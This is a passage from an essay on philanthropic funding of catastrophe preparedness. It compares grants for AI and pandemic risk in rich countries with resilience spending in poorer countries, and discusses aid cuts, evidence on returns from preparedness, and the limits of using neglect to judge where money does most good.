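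Founders Pledge gave a think tank $156,770 for work on the US government, and hopes that other governments will copy the resulting policies. They could, which would make the grant very cheap for what it achieved, but a policy written for the US government may be little use to a ministry with no cyber team. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* lists three grants from October 2026, totalling $250,000, for work on how AI or a conflict in space could lead to nuclear war. These grants mainly fund prevention, through talks, exercises and a study of a shared centre for tracking satellites. If they worked, people in poorer countries would benefit as much as anyone.

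By contrast, the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, exists to help low- and middle-income countries improve their surveillance, laboratories and health workforce. Governments and foundations set it up in 2022, and by early 2025 it had awarded about $885 million to projects in some 75 countries. All of this money was for poorer countries, though much of it passed through international agencies. In 2022 the World Bank and the WHO estimated that pandemic preparedness needed about $10.5 billion more in international funding each year. The fund's total awards by early 2025 were less than a tenth of that amount.

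Then governments cut aid. The United States froze most of its foreign aid in January 2025, cancelled most of the programmes run by USAID, its main aid agency, and closed the agency that July. Britain announced it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027, and other European governments also made cuts. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre, estimated in mid-2025 that health aid from all sources would fall from about $50 billion in 2024 to $39 billion in 2025. That fall is about eleven times the total amount the OpenAI Foundation approved in eight months of 2026.

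The share of the money that reaches poorer countries depends on which spending we count. Ordinary health aid pays for many of the nurses and laboratories that a pandemic would require, and if we include it, poorer countries still receive a great deal. If we count only grants made specifically to reduce global catastrophic risks from AI, the examples here suggest that most of the money stays in rich countries. These examples cover too few funders to establish the share for the whole field, and the largest of those funders has not broken down its spending by country.

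### Measured returns on preparedness

Advocates of preparedness often say that a dollar spent before a disaster saves several dollars afterwards. The best-known figures come from the United States. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared counties over about two decades and estimated that a dollar of preparedness spending averted about $15 of later damage. The National Institute of Building Sciences, a non-profit, modelled federal grants for work such as raising houses above flood level and estimated that each dollar saved about $6.

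Both results are limited evidence about global catastrophes. Healy and Malhotra used records of actual spending and damage, but counties that prepared more may have differed in other ways. The building study modeled future floods, winds and earthquakes. Both mostly count damage in dollars, so a project that protects expensive houses in Florida looks better than one that protects many more people in cheap houses in Mozambique. After a local disaster, the rest of the country can still send help, which it could not do after a global catastrophe.

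Some evidence also comes from poorer countries. The UN agencies UNICEF and the World Food Programme examined preparations they had made in Chad, Madagascar and Pakistan, such as storing supplies in advance. They estimated that each dollar spent would save about two dollars on later relief, and that help would arrive more than a week sooner on average. The agencies were assessing their own spending, and they had to assume what would happen in a future emergency. But their figure covers only savings on relief, so it leaves out the benefit to families of getting food a week earlier.

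Two studies of small, well-defined measures are more convincing. In July 2020 the World Food Programme sent about $53 each by mobile phone to more than 23,000 households in Bangladesh, just before floods on the Jamuna river peaked. Researchers compared them with similar households that the programme had meant to pay but had missed. People who got the money were 36 per cent less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. The households weren't assigned at random, and those with missing phone records may have differed in other ways. The scheme also relied on a good flood forecast, working phones and shops with food to sell, and a global food shock could leave shops without food.

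The other study was a randomised trial of flood-tolerant rice in Odisha, a state in eastern India. Because farmers with the new seed had less to fear from floods, they planted more land, used more fertiliser and borrowed more. The researchers attributed a large part of the expected gain to these extra investments. This is unusually good evidence that a defence can pay for itself in ordinary years, which the simple model leaves out, but it doesn't show that the rice would save many lives in a global famine.

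Pandemics are harder to study. The economist Rachel Glennerster and two colleagues estimated that the world could build enough vaccine capacity to protect 70 per cent of its people within six months of a new virus appearing. This would cost $60 billion at first and $5 billion a year afterwards, and they put the expected gain, after costs, at more than $400 billion. They calculated that gain from the history of epidemics and an assumed speed of vaccine development, rather than measuring it. The factories could be anywhere, so poorer countries would benefit only if the doses reached them.

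COVID-19 offers a rough check on plausible values of s. Watson and colleagues estimate that meeting the WHO's vaccination target would have saved about 600,000 more lives, roughly 5 per cent of the excess deaths outside high-income countries in 2020 and 2021. Meeting it would have taken doses for hundreds of millions of people and the staff to give them. Ten million dollars is almost certainly too little to avert 1 per cent of deaths in poorer countries, unless it changes what governments do. But ten million dollars may also do very little to prevent a pandemic, so s and r may both be tiny, and the comparison between them can still go either way.

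None of these studies compares resilience abroad with prevention in a frontier state. They suggest that some cheap measures in poorer countries work well in the disasters they were designed for. This evidence is enough to justify funding and testing those measures, but not to estimate s reliably.

### Why neglect is not enough

Because few philanthropists work on resilience, Founders Pledge expects a new funder to have a large effect. Effective altruists often make such judgements by splitting the value of a dollar into three factors:

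good done per dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more money) × (% more money per dollar)

Neglect raises only the last factor. Suppose surveillance in one region receives $1 million a year and AI safety research receives $100 million. Another million doubles the first budget but adds only 1 per cent to the second. If the other two factors were equal, the region would be the better choice by a factor of 100. But if the region has no trained laboratory staff, each 1 per cent more money there might solve only a thousandth as much of the problem. Then the research would be ten times better, even though it already has far more money. (The numbers are again invented.)

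How much an extra dollar does depends partly on why other funders have stayed away. Mahajan and Trefethen plausibly argue that public health data are scarce because no single institution has enough incentive to pay for datasets that would benefit everyone. Healy and Malhotra found that American voters rewarded politicians for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for it. Both explanations suggest that projects that would work are going unfunded. But if funders have stayed away because a ministry changes its staff every year and nobody maintains the equipment, new projects may fail for the same reasons.

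A project can also stop being neglected within months. The OpenAI Foundation's first AI resilience grants total more than 800 times Founders Pledge's grant to the think tank, so resilience work in the United States is less neglected than it was. That may strengthen the case for funding work abroad, unless the OpenAI Foundation funds it first. Founders Pledge's fund lists "counterfactual impact" among its criteria, meaning the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it.

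The aid cuts make good opportunities easier to find, because donors can tell why the work is neglected. If a laboratory identified outbreaks reliably until 2025 and closed only because it lost its American funding, a new donor has evidence that it can work. Suppose restoring it costs $200,000 a year, while building another would cost $5 million and take four years. Reopening it soon would be a bargain, provided the technicians are still available and the clinics that sent it samples are still open.

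A donor also has to guess whether the previous funder will start paying again. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, an American programme that forecasts food shortages in poorer countries, went offline in January 2025 when its funding stopped. The US government restored it some months later. A foundation that had taken over the whole cost in February might have bought only those few months of forecasts, and might also have made it easier for the government not to resume its funding.
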